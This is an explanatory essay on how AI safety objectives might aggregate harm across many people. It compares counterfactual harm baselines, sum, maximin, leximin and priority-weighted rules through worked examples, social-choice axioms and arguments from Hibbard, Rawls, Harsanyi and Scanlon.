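# Aggregating harm across many people in an AI safety objective: maximin, leximin, priority weighting and thresholds

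## What must an objective decide when it scores harm to many people?

An AI system's objective is the score used to rank its possible actions in training or planning. If that score is meant to reflect harm, and the system's actions affect more than one person, someone has to choose an aggregation rule, which turns a list of individual harm scores into a ranking of options. The most familiar is the sum rule, which prefers the option with the lowest total harm. Moral philosophers and economists have proposed several alternatives. Maximin judges an option only by how its worst-off person fares. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. A priority-weighted (or prioritarian) rule also adds up harms, but gives an extra harm more weight the worse off its victim already is. Threshold rules treat harms differently on either side of a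 set line, for instance by forbidding any option that pushes someone past it.

Some AI systems have no explicit rule for weighing harm across people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effect on other people, from social alignment, where its goals include the welfare of everyone it affects. One of their examples is a recommendation model that maximises engagement for its operator but harms society by polarising its users' politics. Even without an explicit rule, a system's objective still implies one. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that optimising a plain average, such as ordinary classification accuracy, already amounts to a view about how value should be distributed.

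"Aggregation" can mean several things. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes between combining values (how well or badly people fare), combining votes over what to do, and combining guesses about an uncertain world. Maximin and its alternatives combine values, so their results depend a good deal on where those values come from.

### From an outcome to a harm score

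On the standard philosophical account, a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies this account to AI systems. Averages can hide harm to individuals. Under the definitions in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an action with the better average outcome can still harm a large share of people if its effects vary enough from person to person.

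Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn the idea into a number. Let *u* be the person's utility (her wellbeing as a number) in the outcome that the action caused, *u′* her utility in the outcome that some other action would have caused, and *d* a default utility, roughly what she could reasonably expect. Then

harm = max(0, min(*d*, *u′*) − *u*).

The harm score is the shortfall from the lower of *d* and *u′*, and it is never less than zero. If several other actions were available, the score is the largest figure that any of them gives.

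Their example is a restaurant tip. Alice's bill is $100, the custom is 20%, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so the default is 0.20. Alice has only $5, and the restaurant takes only cash tips. If she leaves the $5, the harm is 0, because she could not have given him more. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she instead has $30, any tip of $20 or more causes 0 harm, even though $30 would be best for the waiter, while a $5 tip causes 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The same $5 tip is more harmful in the second case because Alice could have avoided more of the waiter's shortfall.

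Changing the default in this formula can reverse a decision even when the facts stay the same. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can stay on medication, with utility 0.5, or have surgery that either cures her (utility 1) or, with a small probability *p*, kills her (utility 0). If the default is full health, medication does harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of *p*, so surgery is the less harmful choice. If the patient has got used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.5*p*, so medication is the less harmful choice.

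The harm an objective assigns to an action depends on the baseline. Inaction is an appealing baseline for a machine because "what would have happened anyway" sounds neutral. Consider a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive. Compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered on their own. Beckers and colleagues instead compare all the available actions and take a cure as the default, which gives 16% for the first treatment and 20% for the second. They raise the serious objection that, with inaction as the baseline, a doctor who treats no one would count as doing no harm.

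Researchers who try to stop AI agents from causing side effects have run into a version of the same problem. They penalise an agent for departures from a baseline state, which, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, is often the state that would follow if the agent did nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares three baselines. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for changes it did not cause. A baseline in which the agent has never acted avoids this, but the agent can be penalised repeatedly for a single past action. The stepwise baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, so doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. This prevents the repeated penalties but does nothing to close the doctor's loophole.

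Some critics would drop comparisons of this kind altogether. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, use three tuberculosis treatments to show that pairwise harm can be circular, with B less harmful than A, C less harmful than B, and C more harmful than A. This can happen with just three equally common types of patient. One type does best on C, then B, then A; another on B, then A, then C; and the third on A, then C, then B. Two thirds of patients then do better on B than on A, two thirds do better on C than on B, and two thirds do better on A than on C. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility. A less drastic fix is to give each option one score against one fixed baseline, since single numbers cannot form a circle.

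### The worst-off person and the most harmed person

"Protect the worst off" can mean two different things that are easy to confuse. Suppose an AI system that manages public benefits has to choose between options X and Y, and wellbeing is scored from 0 to 100. Ana's baseline is her present level of 20, and Ben's is his present level of 90.

| | Ana's wellbeing | Ben's wellbeing | Harm to Ana | Harm to Ben |
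|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20 | 90 | – | – |
| Option X | 15 | 90 | 5 | 0 |
| Option Y | 20 | 50 | 0 | 40 |

Under Y, Ana is the worst-off person, but the system harms Ben most. Two rules that could both fairly be called maximin disagree here. A rule that raises the lowest level of wellbeing picks Y, where that level is 20 rather than 15. A rule that keeps the largest harm small picks X, where that harm is 5 rather than 40.

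It isn't obvious that either should win outright. *On Limited Aggregation* sets out the view of the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, who lets both count. On his view, a person's claim to help is stronger the more wellbeing she stands to gain and the lower the level she would gain it from. The choice of baseline can also settle the matter. If harm is each person's shortfall from a shared line at 100, X produces harms of 85 and 10 and Y produces harms of 80 and 50, so the rule that minimizes the largest harm now picks Y. An engineer who chooses between personal baselines and a shared one therefore also chooses between Ana and Ben, perhaps without noticing.

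### What has to be comparable between people

All of this compares Ana's wellbeing with Ben's, but there is no shared scale for doing so, and the rules differ in the kinds of comparison they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of level (is Ana at least as well off as Ben?), of units (is Ana's loss twice Ben's?) and of zero (is Ana above or below a fixed point?). Maximin and leximin require only comparisons of level, while the sum rule requires comparisons of units.

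For example, option A gives two people harms of 4 and 4, and option B gives them 1 and 6. The totals are 8 and 7, so the sum rule selects B. Maximin selects A because its largest harm is 4, compared with 6 under B. Squaring every score keeps all the scores in the same order. The largest harms become 16 and 36, so maximin still selects A, but the totals become 32 and 37, so the sum rule switches to A. If we instead add 10 to the first person's original scores under both options, the totals are 18 and 17, so the sum rule still selects B. The largest harms become 14 and 11, so maximin switches to B.

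Maximin needs more than the order of people's levels when it is applied to harm scores. A harm score is the difference between a baseline and an outcome, so ranking Ana's drop from 20 to 15 against Ben's drop from 90 to 50 requires differences that are comparable between people. The order of levels is enough only when maximin is applied to the levels themselves or when everyone has the same baseline. Priority-weighted rules require the most, both a common unit and a meaningful zero, because shifting everyone's level changes how much weight each person gets.

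Beckers and colleagues warn that adding up harms assumes that a harm of 1 to one person is the same as a harm of 1 to another. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines utilities as comparable exactly when some common unit can express them all, and even utilities measured in money at common prices can fail that test. In practice, designers often stipulate the unit. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) rescales each stakeholder's list of preference weights to the same length before averaging, and mentions that another scaling would also work. Rescaling gives everyone an equal say, which is a decent reason to do it, but it doesn't show that one person's suffering is equal to another's.

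The problem is more serious for reward models, which predict how people would rate an output and supply the score for further training. Their data record which of two responses a person preferred, and in the usual statistical model the odds of that choice depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward for one group of users therefore fits the data just as well. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that under mild conditions only a weighted sum of rewards (plus a constant) gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the data, which rules out maximin.

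Scoring each group by its gain or loss against a fixed baseline can avoid this problem, because the added 10 cancels. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures each person's welfare against a model that picks between responses at random, and its framework includes maximin as a well-defined special case. The approach still assumes that one unit of reward is worth the same to everybody, which in this framework is close to assuming that everybody chooses with the same amount of noise.

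### Where the rule can sit

An aggregation rule can enter an AI system as a reward, a planning cost, a constraint or a training loss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to shape a language model's behaviour, the rule is in the reward, even if no one has written it down. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, if people's utilities are linear in the features the model uses, training on pooled anonymous ratings has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as answering each query by picking one rater at random and following that rater's choice. Putting a better rule into the reward may not be enough, because the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cautions that a reward model can have a desirable aggregation property that the behaviour it produces lacks.

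A system that plans, such as a driverless car comparing trajectories, can instead score the harms of each candidate action and count the aggregate against that action. Baum and Slavkovik split such a decision into three steps: scoring the options, filtering out the impermissible ones and choosing among the rest. In their example, a content moderator must remove or keep a famous war photograph that shows a naked child. If removing it gets 3 "moral points", keeping it gets 4, and any positive score is permissible, both options pass the filter and the photograph stays up.

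A planning cost is part of the score used to compare options, while a constraint limits which options the system can choose. Under a constraint, the system maximises something else, but only among options that keep each person's harm within bounds. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this using 2,387 people's preferences over language-model responses. Maximising total welfare without a constraint left some people worse off than under the random model, as did ordinary pooled training. Setting a floor under each person's welfare prevented this but lowered average welfare, and raising the floor lowered it further.

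In a training loss, the harm is usually a prediction error, and the people often appear as groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) instead subtracts from each group's loss the lowest loss that any model could reach on that group, then minimises the largest difference. Suppose one group's data are so noisy that no model gets below 0.30, and the current model is at 0.32, while another group is at 0.20 and could be at 0.05. The noisy group has the higher loss, but it is only 0.02 above its minimum, while the other group is 0.15 above its own.

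### Four options for 1,000 people

The rules are easier to compare with these difficulties set aside. Suppose an AI system must choose among four options that affect the same 1,000 people. Everyone has the same baseline, the harm scores are fully comparable, and each option is certain to produce its scores.

| Option | Harm to one person | Harm to each of the other 999 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
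| B | 59 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 60 |
| D | 40 | 10 |

Maximin is named for scores where higher is better, so the rule maximises the minimum. Here, zero means no harm and higher numbers are worse, so the rule minimises the maximum. Hubin makes this point in *Minimizing Maximin* about one person choosing under ignorance, for whom maximising the smallest gain is the same as minimising the largest loss. The equivalence also holds across people as long as they share a baseline, as these 1,000 people do but Ana and Ben did not.

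Option A harms one person and leaves the other 999 unharmed. Option B reduces that person's harm by one point but adds 50 points of harm for each of the others. Option C harms everyone as much as A harms that one person. Option D reduces the largest harm to 40 but puts the other 999 people at 10 each.

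## How do maximin, leximin and priority-weighted rules rank the same outcomes?

Let *h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ be the harm scores of the *n* people an option affects. The sum rule ranks options by the total, *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ, and maximin ranks them by the largest score, max(*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ), in both cases with the lowest figure first. Leximin compares whole lists. Sort each option's scores from largest to smallest and read down the two lists together until they differ. The option with the lower score at that place is better, and if the lists never differ the options are equally good. A priority-weighted rule ranks options by *f*(*h*₁) + … + *f*(*h*ₙ), where *f* is a curve that gets steeper as it rises, so that going from 50 to 51 adds more than going from 0 to 1. (The weighting can sit directly on the harm scores here because all 1,000 people share a baseline.)

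The rules all rank D above B and B above C, because each of the 1,000 people does better under D than under B, and better under B than under C. They disagree only about where A belongs. Under A, 999 people do better than under C and one does equally badly.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 | 50,009 | 60,000 | 10,030 | A, D, B, C |
| Sum of squares | 3,600 | 2,500,981 | 3,600,000 | 101,500 | A, D, B, C |
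| Sum of fourth powers | 12.96 million | 6,256 million | 12,960 million | 12.55 million | D, A, B, C |
| Maximin | 60 | 59 | 60 | 40 | D, B, then A and C tied |
| Leximin | 60, 0, 0, … | 59, 50, 50, … | 60, 60, 60, … | 40, 10, 10, … | D, B, A, C |

Maximin ties A with C. Leximin ranks A above C because the second entry in A's list is 0 and the second entry in C's is 60. But leximin keeps maximin's other odd result, ranking B above A because B's largest harm is one point lower.

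### How much curvature?

The usual choice for *f* is a power, *f*(*h*) = *h*ᵖ. In *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, Cousins (2023) explains that a standard set of axioms leads to sums of powers or logarithms, and that for harms the power must be above 1. At *p* = 1 the rule is the sum rule. Below 1, it favors concentrating harm on one person. For example, at *p* = ½, harms of 8 and 0 score about 2.8, which is better than the score of 4 for harms of 4 and 4.

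The value of *p* determines how many smaller harms outweigh a larger one. Harms of size *a* to *m* people outweigh one harm of size *b* when *m* is greater than (*b*/*a*)ᵖ. One harm of 60 therefore weighs as much as 6 harms of 10 at *p* = 1, 36 at *p* = 2, 216 at *p* = 3 and 1,296 at *p* = 4. Option D contains 999 harms of 10 and one of 40. At *p* = 3 the totals are 216,000 for A and 1,063,000 for D, so A ranks clearly higher. At *p* = 4 they are 12,960,000 and 12,550,000, so D ranks narrowly higher. The ranking switches at about *p* = 3.98.

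The harms are the same in both calculations, so the choice of *p* alone changes the ranking. A designer who picks *p* = 3 because cubes are convenient has decided that A's one victim should bear 60 points so that the others bear none. Picking *p* = 4 reverses that decision. It would be more honest to decide first how many harms of 10 are as bad as one of 60, and then calculate *p* from that number.

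The rule prefers B to A if its curvature is high enough, which takes a power of about 42. At that power, one harm of 60 counts twice as much as a harm of 59 and as much as 2,116 harms of 50. The power rule then ranks all four options in the same order as leximin.

The curvature can also be in the harm scores themselves. Squaring every score and then adding gives the same ranking as using *p* = 2 on the original scores, so a team that simply adds its scores may have built a strong priority for the worst off into its measure of harm, or the reverse.

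An alternative to the power function is the exponential, *f*(*h*) = eᵏʰ, where *k* sets the curvature. Adding 10 to every score leaves the exponential's ranking unchanged but doubling every score can alter it, while the reverse is true of a power rule. The exponential therefore suits scores whose zero point is arbitrary but whose unit is not. It behaves much like the power function on the four options. A beats D at *k* = 0.13 and loses to it at 0.14, and B overtakes A at about 0.76.

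Cousins also describes Gini rules, which weight people by rank and give the largest weight to the largest harm. The simplest mixes the largest harm with the average harm. If *w* is the weight on the largest harm, D beats A once *w* passes about one third, and B beats A only when *w* is above 98%. I find this the easiest of the three to explain to someone who has to approve the number, but it has a drawback involving separability, discussed below.

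As *p* grows, the power rule approaches maximin. The power mean, which is the *p*-th root of the average of the *h*ᵖ, ranks options in the same order as the sum of powers. It always lies between the largest harm divided by *n*^(1/*p*) and the largest harm itself. For 1,000 people, that divisor is 5.6 at *p* = 4, about 2 at *p* = 10, 1.07 at *p* = 100 and 1.007 at *p* = 1,000. Option A's power mean at these values of *p* is 10.7, 30.1, 56.0 and 59.6, approaching 60.

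C's power mean is 60 at every *p*, however, so A stays ahead of C no matter how large *p* gets, and the two tie only in the limit. As *p* grows, the power means converge to maximin's values, but the ranking of any two given options eventually matches leximin's. Economists have known this since the 1970s. *Extreme inequality aversion without separability* credits Hammond's *A note on extreme inequality aversion* (1975), among others, with formally linking leximin to extreme inequality aversion. It adds that without separability the limit is a wider class of rules, all of which give priority to the worst off.

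### The axioms that separate the rules

Economists compare aggregation rules by the axioms they satisfy. Stated for harm scores, the main ones are these:

- **Anonymity**: swapping the scores of two people makes no difference.
- **Weak Pareto**: if everyone's harm is lower, the option is better. **Strong Pareto**: it is enough that one person's harm is lower and nobody's is higher.
- **Pigou–Dalton**: moving some harm from a more harmed person to a less harmed one, without changing the total or reversing their order, is an improvement.
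- **Hammond equity**: the same, but the total may rise by any amount. If the more harmed person's score falls at all, the less harmed person's score may rise as far as it likes, provided that it does not overtake.
- **Separability**: people whose harm is the same under both options do not affect the ranking of those options.
- **Continuity**: tiny changes in the scores do not make a ranking jump.

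| | Sum | Power, *p* > 1 | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak Pareto | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong Pareto | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Pigou–Dalton | only as a tie | yes | sometimes a tie | yes |
| Hammond equity | no | no | yes | yes |
| Separability | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Continuity | yes | yes | yes | no |

Whether the sum rule satisfies Pigou–Dalton depends on how the principle is stated. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders*, require a Pigou–Dalton transfer to make the outcome strictly better. The sum rule fails this version because the transfer leaves the total unchanged. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, requires only that the transfer not make the outcome worse, so the sum rule passes.

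A simple example shows that maximin is not separable. Suppose two people have harms of 60 and 0 under one option and 40 and 10 under another. If a third person has a harm of 5 either way, maximin ranks the second option higher. If the third person has a harm of 70 either way, maximin ranks the options equally, even though the choice doesn't affect that person. The mixed rule fails separability for a related reason, since the third person can occupy the rank that carries the extra weight.

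### Where leximin comes from

Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity. Comparing A with B shows how the proof works. In A, one person is at 60 and 999 are at 0. Suppose we lower the first person's harm by 1/999 of a point and raise one other person's from 0 to 50. By Hammond equity, the result is at least as good, because the more harmed person gained and is still the more harmed of the two. Repeating this for each of the other 998 people leaves the first person at 59 and everyone else at 50, which is option B. Since no step made things worse, B must be at least as good as A.

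Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2017), in *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities*, turn this into a general proof. They show that whenever leximin ranks one list above another, a finite series of steps leads from the worse list to the better one. Each step is a swap of names, a Hammond transfer or an improvement for one person. Any rule that satisfies the three axioms must accept every step, and so must agree with leximin. They also prove a version for cases where less is better, such as sharing out waste. The resulting rule, which they call "antileximax", is leximin for harm scores.

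That proof needs Pareto. Gravel and colleagues find that, with only anonymity and Hammond equity, two lists are comparable only when the more equal one has a lower harm at the highest rank where they differ and a higher harm at the lowest. Those two axioms cannot rank A against C, because everyone in C suffers the same severe harm.

The argument therefore depends on Hammond equity, which egalitarians have reason to doubt. Bosmans and Ooghe (2013), in *A characterization of maximin*, compare four people with wellbeing levels of 10, 100, 1,000 and 1,000 to four with 11, 11, 1,000 and 1,000. Hammond equity favours the second group, in which one person has gained 1 and another has lost 89. Yet the second group is more unequal by the Gini index and several other standard measures, since the person who fell from 100 is now much further below the two at 1,000.

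Bosmans and Ooghe respond with a weaker axiom that applies only when there is a single worst-off person and everybody else is equally well off, so that closing the gap clearly reduces inequality. Only maximin satisfies this axiom together with anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity. A and B meet the axiom's conditions, so using the weaker axiom does not avoid the verdict that B is at least as good as A.

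Sakamoto shows that leximin also follows if Hammond equity is replaced with two principles that sound more moderate, alongside anonymity and strong Pareto. The first is that slight benefits to many people must not outweigh a large benefit to one. More precisely, for any given gain to a person, there is some small loss that any number of better-off people should bear to provide it. The second, replication invariance, is that duplicating the whole population does not change which option is better.

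Suppose that adding 0.1 points of harm to each of many people is acceptable if it relieves someone else of 1 point. In 500 copies of option A, 500 people are at 60 and 499,500 are at 0. Relieving the 500 of one point each, one person at a time, brings them to 59. Each of these 500 steps adds only 0.1 points, but always to the same 499,500 people, who end at 50. The result is 500 copies of B, so by replication invariance, B is at least as good as A.

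### What the rule is allowed to compare

The other classic derivation of leximin starts from what information the planner may compare between people. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, vary these comparisons while keeping three axioms fixed: anonymity, strong Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that the ranking of two options depends only on how people fare under those two.

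If the planner can compare gains and losses across people but not levels, only the sum rule is left. Two lists with the same total, such as harms of 7 and 1 and harms of 4 and 4, must then rank equally. Under anonymity, order does not matter, so each list can be sorted from largest to smallest. Because levels can't be compared, the planner may shift each person's zero, and so may subtract the smaller of the two entries at each place from both lists. That leaves 3 and 0 in one list and 0 and 3 in the other. Sorted again, the lists are identical, so the options are equally good. Strong Pareto then ranks a list with a lower total as better.

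A planner who can compare levels of harm but not the sizes of gains and losses can use only the order of the numbers. For example, two changes might both start from harms of 60 and 0. The first leads to 10 and 5, which looks like a clear improvement, and the second to 59 and 50, which looks much worse than the starting point. The planner cannot distinguish them, because in both the more harmed person gains, the less harmed person loses, and neither overtakes the other. Any rule the planner uses must therefore approve both or reject both. With separability added, d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that the rule must side either with the worse-off person in every such conflict or with the better-off person in every one. A minimal equity axiom rules out the second possibility, leaving leximin.

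This makes leximin's extremism look more like a consequence of missing information than a moral insight. D'Aspremont and Gevers reject the argument that leximin is attractive because it needs less data. They argue that it doesn't really need less once a planner compares people at all. Their objection is even stronger for an AI system whose harm scores rest on different personal baselines, because comparing those scores already means comparing gains and losses, which removes the main reason for ignoring their size.

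*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) applies Hammond equity to shortfalls from a standard. It restricts the condition to changes that involve the person with the largest shortfall, and uses this restricted version to characterise the rule that minimises the largest shortfall.

### Leximin has no score

Leximin is not continuous, and this has practical consequences. Consider an option that gives one person a harm of 59.999 and everybody else 59. Leximin ranks it above A, and would do so for any harm to that person below 60. At exactly 60, leximin ranks A higher. A measurement error in the third decimal place of one person's score can therefore decide whether 999 people suffer a harm of 59.

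No formula can turn leximin into a single number if harm can take any value on a continuous scale. Suppose such a score existed for two people. For each level *x* above zero, harms of *x* and 0 are better than harms of *x* and *x*, so the score must leave a gap between them. The gaps for different levels cannot overlap, because both lists at a lower *x* are better than both lists at a higher one. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level would need a fraction of its own, but there are more possible values of *x* than there are fractions. The argument rules out discontinuous scores as well as continuous ones. Dubey and Laguzzi find a similar result for infinitely many generations, where a numerical score can satisfy a strict form of Hammond equity if and only if the possible levels of wellbeing are countable.

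If harms are measured on a coarse scale, a single score can reproduce leximin. With whole-number harms and 1,000 people, summing 1,000ʰ over everyone, where *h* is each person's harm, gives exactly the leximin ranking, because one harm of 60 outweighs 999 harms of 59. This is the exponential rule with *k* at about 6.9. In practice, a single harm of 60 contributes 10¹⁸⁰ and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so adding harms of 50 for the other 999 people leaves the stored total unchanged. Rounding thus creates a flat region, a range of different harms over which the objective stays the same.

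Leximin's lack of a score matters most when the system also has a task to perform. The standard objective is task reward minus some multiple of harm, averaged over the possible outcomes when the result is uncertain, but leximin produces no number to multiply or average. A designer could rank options by harm first and use reward to break ties, but on a fine scale two options almost never have identical lists of harms, so reward would hardly ever affect the choice. If reward came first, the same would be true of harm. It is more workable to require a minimum level of task performance and apply leximin among the options that meet it, or to replace exact leximin with a power rule, which does produce a number.

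Even then, ranking the harms does not settle how to trade them off against the reward. The total and the power mean rank the options identically but would weigh very differently against a task reward. At *p* = 4, A's total exceeds D's by 410,000, while their power means, 10.67 and 10.58, differ by 0.09. Cousins adds axioms to fix the scale, so that doubling every harm doubles the result, which points to the power mean. The designer still has to decide how many units of reward one unit of the power mean is worth.

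### How to find the leximin option

With four options, a computer can apply leximin by sorting each option's list of harms and comparing the sorted lists. When the options form a continuous range, the usual method is to minimize the largest harm, hold constant any individual harms that cannot be reduced further, and repeat for the remaining people.

Suppose a scheduling system uses leximin to divide nine hours of nursing among three patients whose harms would otherwise be 10, 8 and 4. Each hour removes one point, but no amount of care brings the first patient below 6. The system first minimises the largest harm. The lowest it can reach is 6, which takes four hours for the first patient and two for the second. It then keeps the first patient at 6 and divides the other five hours to minimise the larger of the two remaining harms, and both end at 3.5. Maximin would also allow the system to stop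 after the first step, with harms of 6, 6 and 4 and three hours unused.

Each round fixes at least one person's harm level, so 1,000 people need at most 1,000 rounds. This guarantee requires that options can be blended. If the only choices are harms of 6 and 2 or harms of 2 and 6, the lowest maximum is 6, but each person has an option where their harm is only 2, so the method can't fix either person's level and stalls. A variant avoids this by minimising the largest harm, then the sum of the two largest, then the sum of the three largest, and so on.

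Leximin depends on exact ties, but large problems can often be solved only approximately. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) defines an approximate leximin solution for lotteries over options, using benefits, where higher is better. With an accuracy factor of 0.9, for example, the expected benefits a lottery gives people must be at least as good, by leximin, as 90% of those from any other lottery. This standard is sensible, but it loses some of the precision that distinguishes leximin from other rules.

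### Hibbard's objective

Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), first circulated in 2014, made an early attempt to write such a rule into the objective of an advanced AI and ran into several of these problems. It describes an agent that learns a detailed model of human society, shows each simulated person a possible future, and gets back a rating between 0 and 1. The agent's basic objective is the average rating.

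Hibbard then considers having the agent maximise the lowest rating that anyone gives. This alternative is based on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the least well off. Hibbard decides against it. He argues that an agent that helped only the least contented person would be politically unrealistic, since even the most progressive societies do not exclude everyone else from help. He adds that some people may be inconsolable.

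The agent also needs a rule for counting people who die. If it counts them as 0 and predicts that the person with the lowest rating will die, the minimum may stay at 0 whatever it does. If it leaves them out, it can raise the minimum by letting the person with the lowest rating die.

Hibbard's objective is a priority-weighted average. Each rating passes through a function *f* that always rises but flattens as ratings increase. The curve for harms steepens instead, because higher numbers there are worse. Hibbard compares *f* to progressive taxation. If *f* were the square root, for instance, raising one person's rating from 0.04 to 0.09 would count as much as raising another's from 0.64 to 0.81. Hibbard does not choose a particular function, and notes that how much protection minorities get depends on which one the designers pick.

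## Should one severe harm outweigh any number of smaller ones?

In the running example, the moral dispute is mostly about the choice between A and D. Moving from A to D reduces one person's harm by 20 points and adds 10 points to each of 999 others. Maximin and leximin rank D above A, the sum rule ranks A above D, and a priority-weighted rule can rank either one higher. The best-known arguments about such trades often support a different rule from the one people cite them for.

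### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Rawls, whose idea Hibbard considered and rejected, asks in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) what principles people would agree on for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", where none of them knew which place in it they would occupy. He thought a chooser there would judge each arrangement by its worst position. He listed three circumstances that make such caution reasonable: the chooser has no basis for estimating probabilities, she cares little about gains above the minimum she can secure, and the other arrangements include outcomes she could hardly accept.

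The four-option example doesn't meet those conditions, because the chooser knows that there are 1,000 places and that A makes exactly one of them bad, and the 10 points she would probably suffer under D are not negligible. Rawls also meant his principles only for the institutions of a society's basic structure, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes that scholars disagree about whether private corporations belong to that structure. In "Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion" (1974), Rawls wrote that maximin is not meant for small-scale cases such as how a doctor should treat her patients.

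Rawls's difference principle, his rule for social and economic inequalities, is usually read as leximin. But Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, point out that Rawls gave priority to the total or average benefits of a least advantaged group, which includes more people than the strictly worst off. If the group is the 100 most harmed people, its average harm is 0.6 under A and 10.3 under D, so A is much better. D is better only if the group is one or two people.

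The economist John Harsanyi had used a version of the veil in the 1950s and reached a different conclusion. In "Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?" (1975), he argues that someone who doesn't know her place should treat every place as equally likely and choose the best average. Under A she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harm of 60, an expected harm of 0.06, compared with 10.03 under D. To show how strange maximin is as a rule for individual choice, he imagines a New Yorker with a bad job who is offered a good one in Chicago. Taking it means flying, and the plane could crash. Under maximin, she must stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash.

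Another of Harsanyi's examples counts against only one version of maximin. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months from treatment. Harsanyi says that Rawls's principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, which he finds unacceptable. But if the doctor measures harm by what each patient would lose without treatment, the healthy patient stands to lose decades, so a rule that minimises the largest harm treats that patient, as Harsanyi wants.

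Equal odds do not settle the matter either, because a chooser can accept them and still be cautious. The philosopher Lara Buchak also derives her principles from choice behind a veil, and *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* describes the result as a rank-weighted sum, much like the Gini rules. The veil therefore leads to maximin, a rank-weighted sum or a plain sum, depending on the attitude to risk the theorist gives the chooser. Harsanyi would answer that his utilities already include that attitude, so adding more caution would count it twice. On his scale, a harm of 60 is six times as bad as a harm of 10 only if the person would be indifferent between suffering 10 for certain and taking a one-in-six chance of 60.

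Rawls also objected that utilitarians distribute benefits among people as if they were stages of a single life. This is a serious objection to the sum rule, but his own veil of ignorance is open to it too, because a lone chooser who weighs 1,000 possible lives as her own prospects treats a conflict between people as one person's gamble.

### A theorem that needs no veil

Harsanyi's other argument, his aggregation theorem of 1955, does not use the veil of ignorance. It assumes that each individual ranks risky prospects by expected utility, that society does the same, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. If utilities are comparable and everyone counts alike, the weights are equal.

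Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people suffers a harm of 60, while the other suffers none. Each has an expected harm of 30, so each is indifferent between the toss and a certain harm of 30. Society must then be indifferent between the toss and a certain harm of 30 to each person. Anonymity makes the two possible results of the toss equally bad, so a society that goes by expected utility must rate the toss as bad as either result. Harms of 60 and 0 are therefore as bad as harms of 30 and 30, as the sum rule implies.

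Maximin, leximin and priority-weighted rules all rank 30 and 30 as better, so their defenders have to give up a premise. They can deny that society should defer to individuals' attitudes to risk, or that it should go by expected utility. The economist Amartya Sen instead argued that utilities in Harsanyi's sense represent choices under risk and need not measure how well off anyone is. If wellbeing is a curved function of those utilities, a plain sum of utilities could be a priority-weighted sum of wellbeing.

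Sen's point applies to the harm scores in an AI objective. Scores taken from an injury scale are not utilities of Harsanyi's kind unless someone has shown that they predict which gambles people would accept. Without that evidence, Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to add the scores up unweighted.

### Jones in the transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains the most famous case on the other side. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station by heavy electrical equipment that has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match with an hour left. In a passage that Sakamoto quotes, Scanlon asks whether it matters if one million or a hundred million people are watching. He thinks it doesn't, and that the rescuers should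 not wait.

His reason is that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects. Each viewer can object only to her own loss of 15 minutes of football, and that objection is far weaker than Jones's. Because no single person suffers the viewers' combined loss, no one can object to it.

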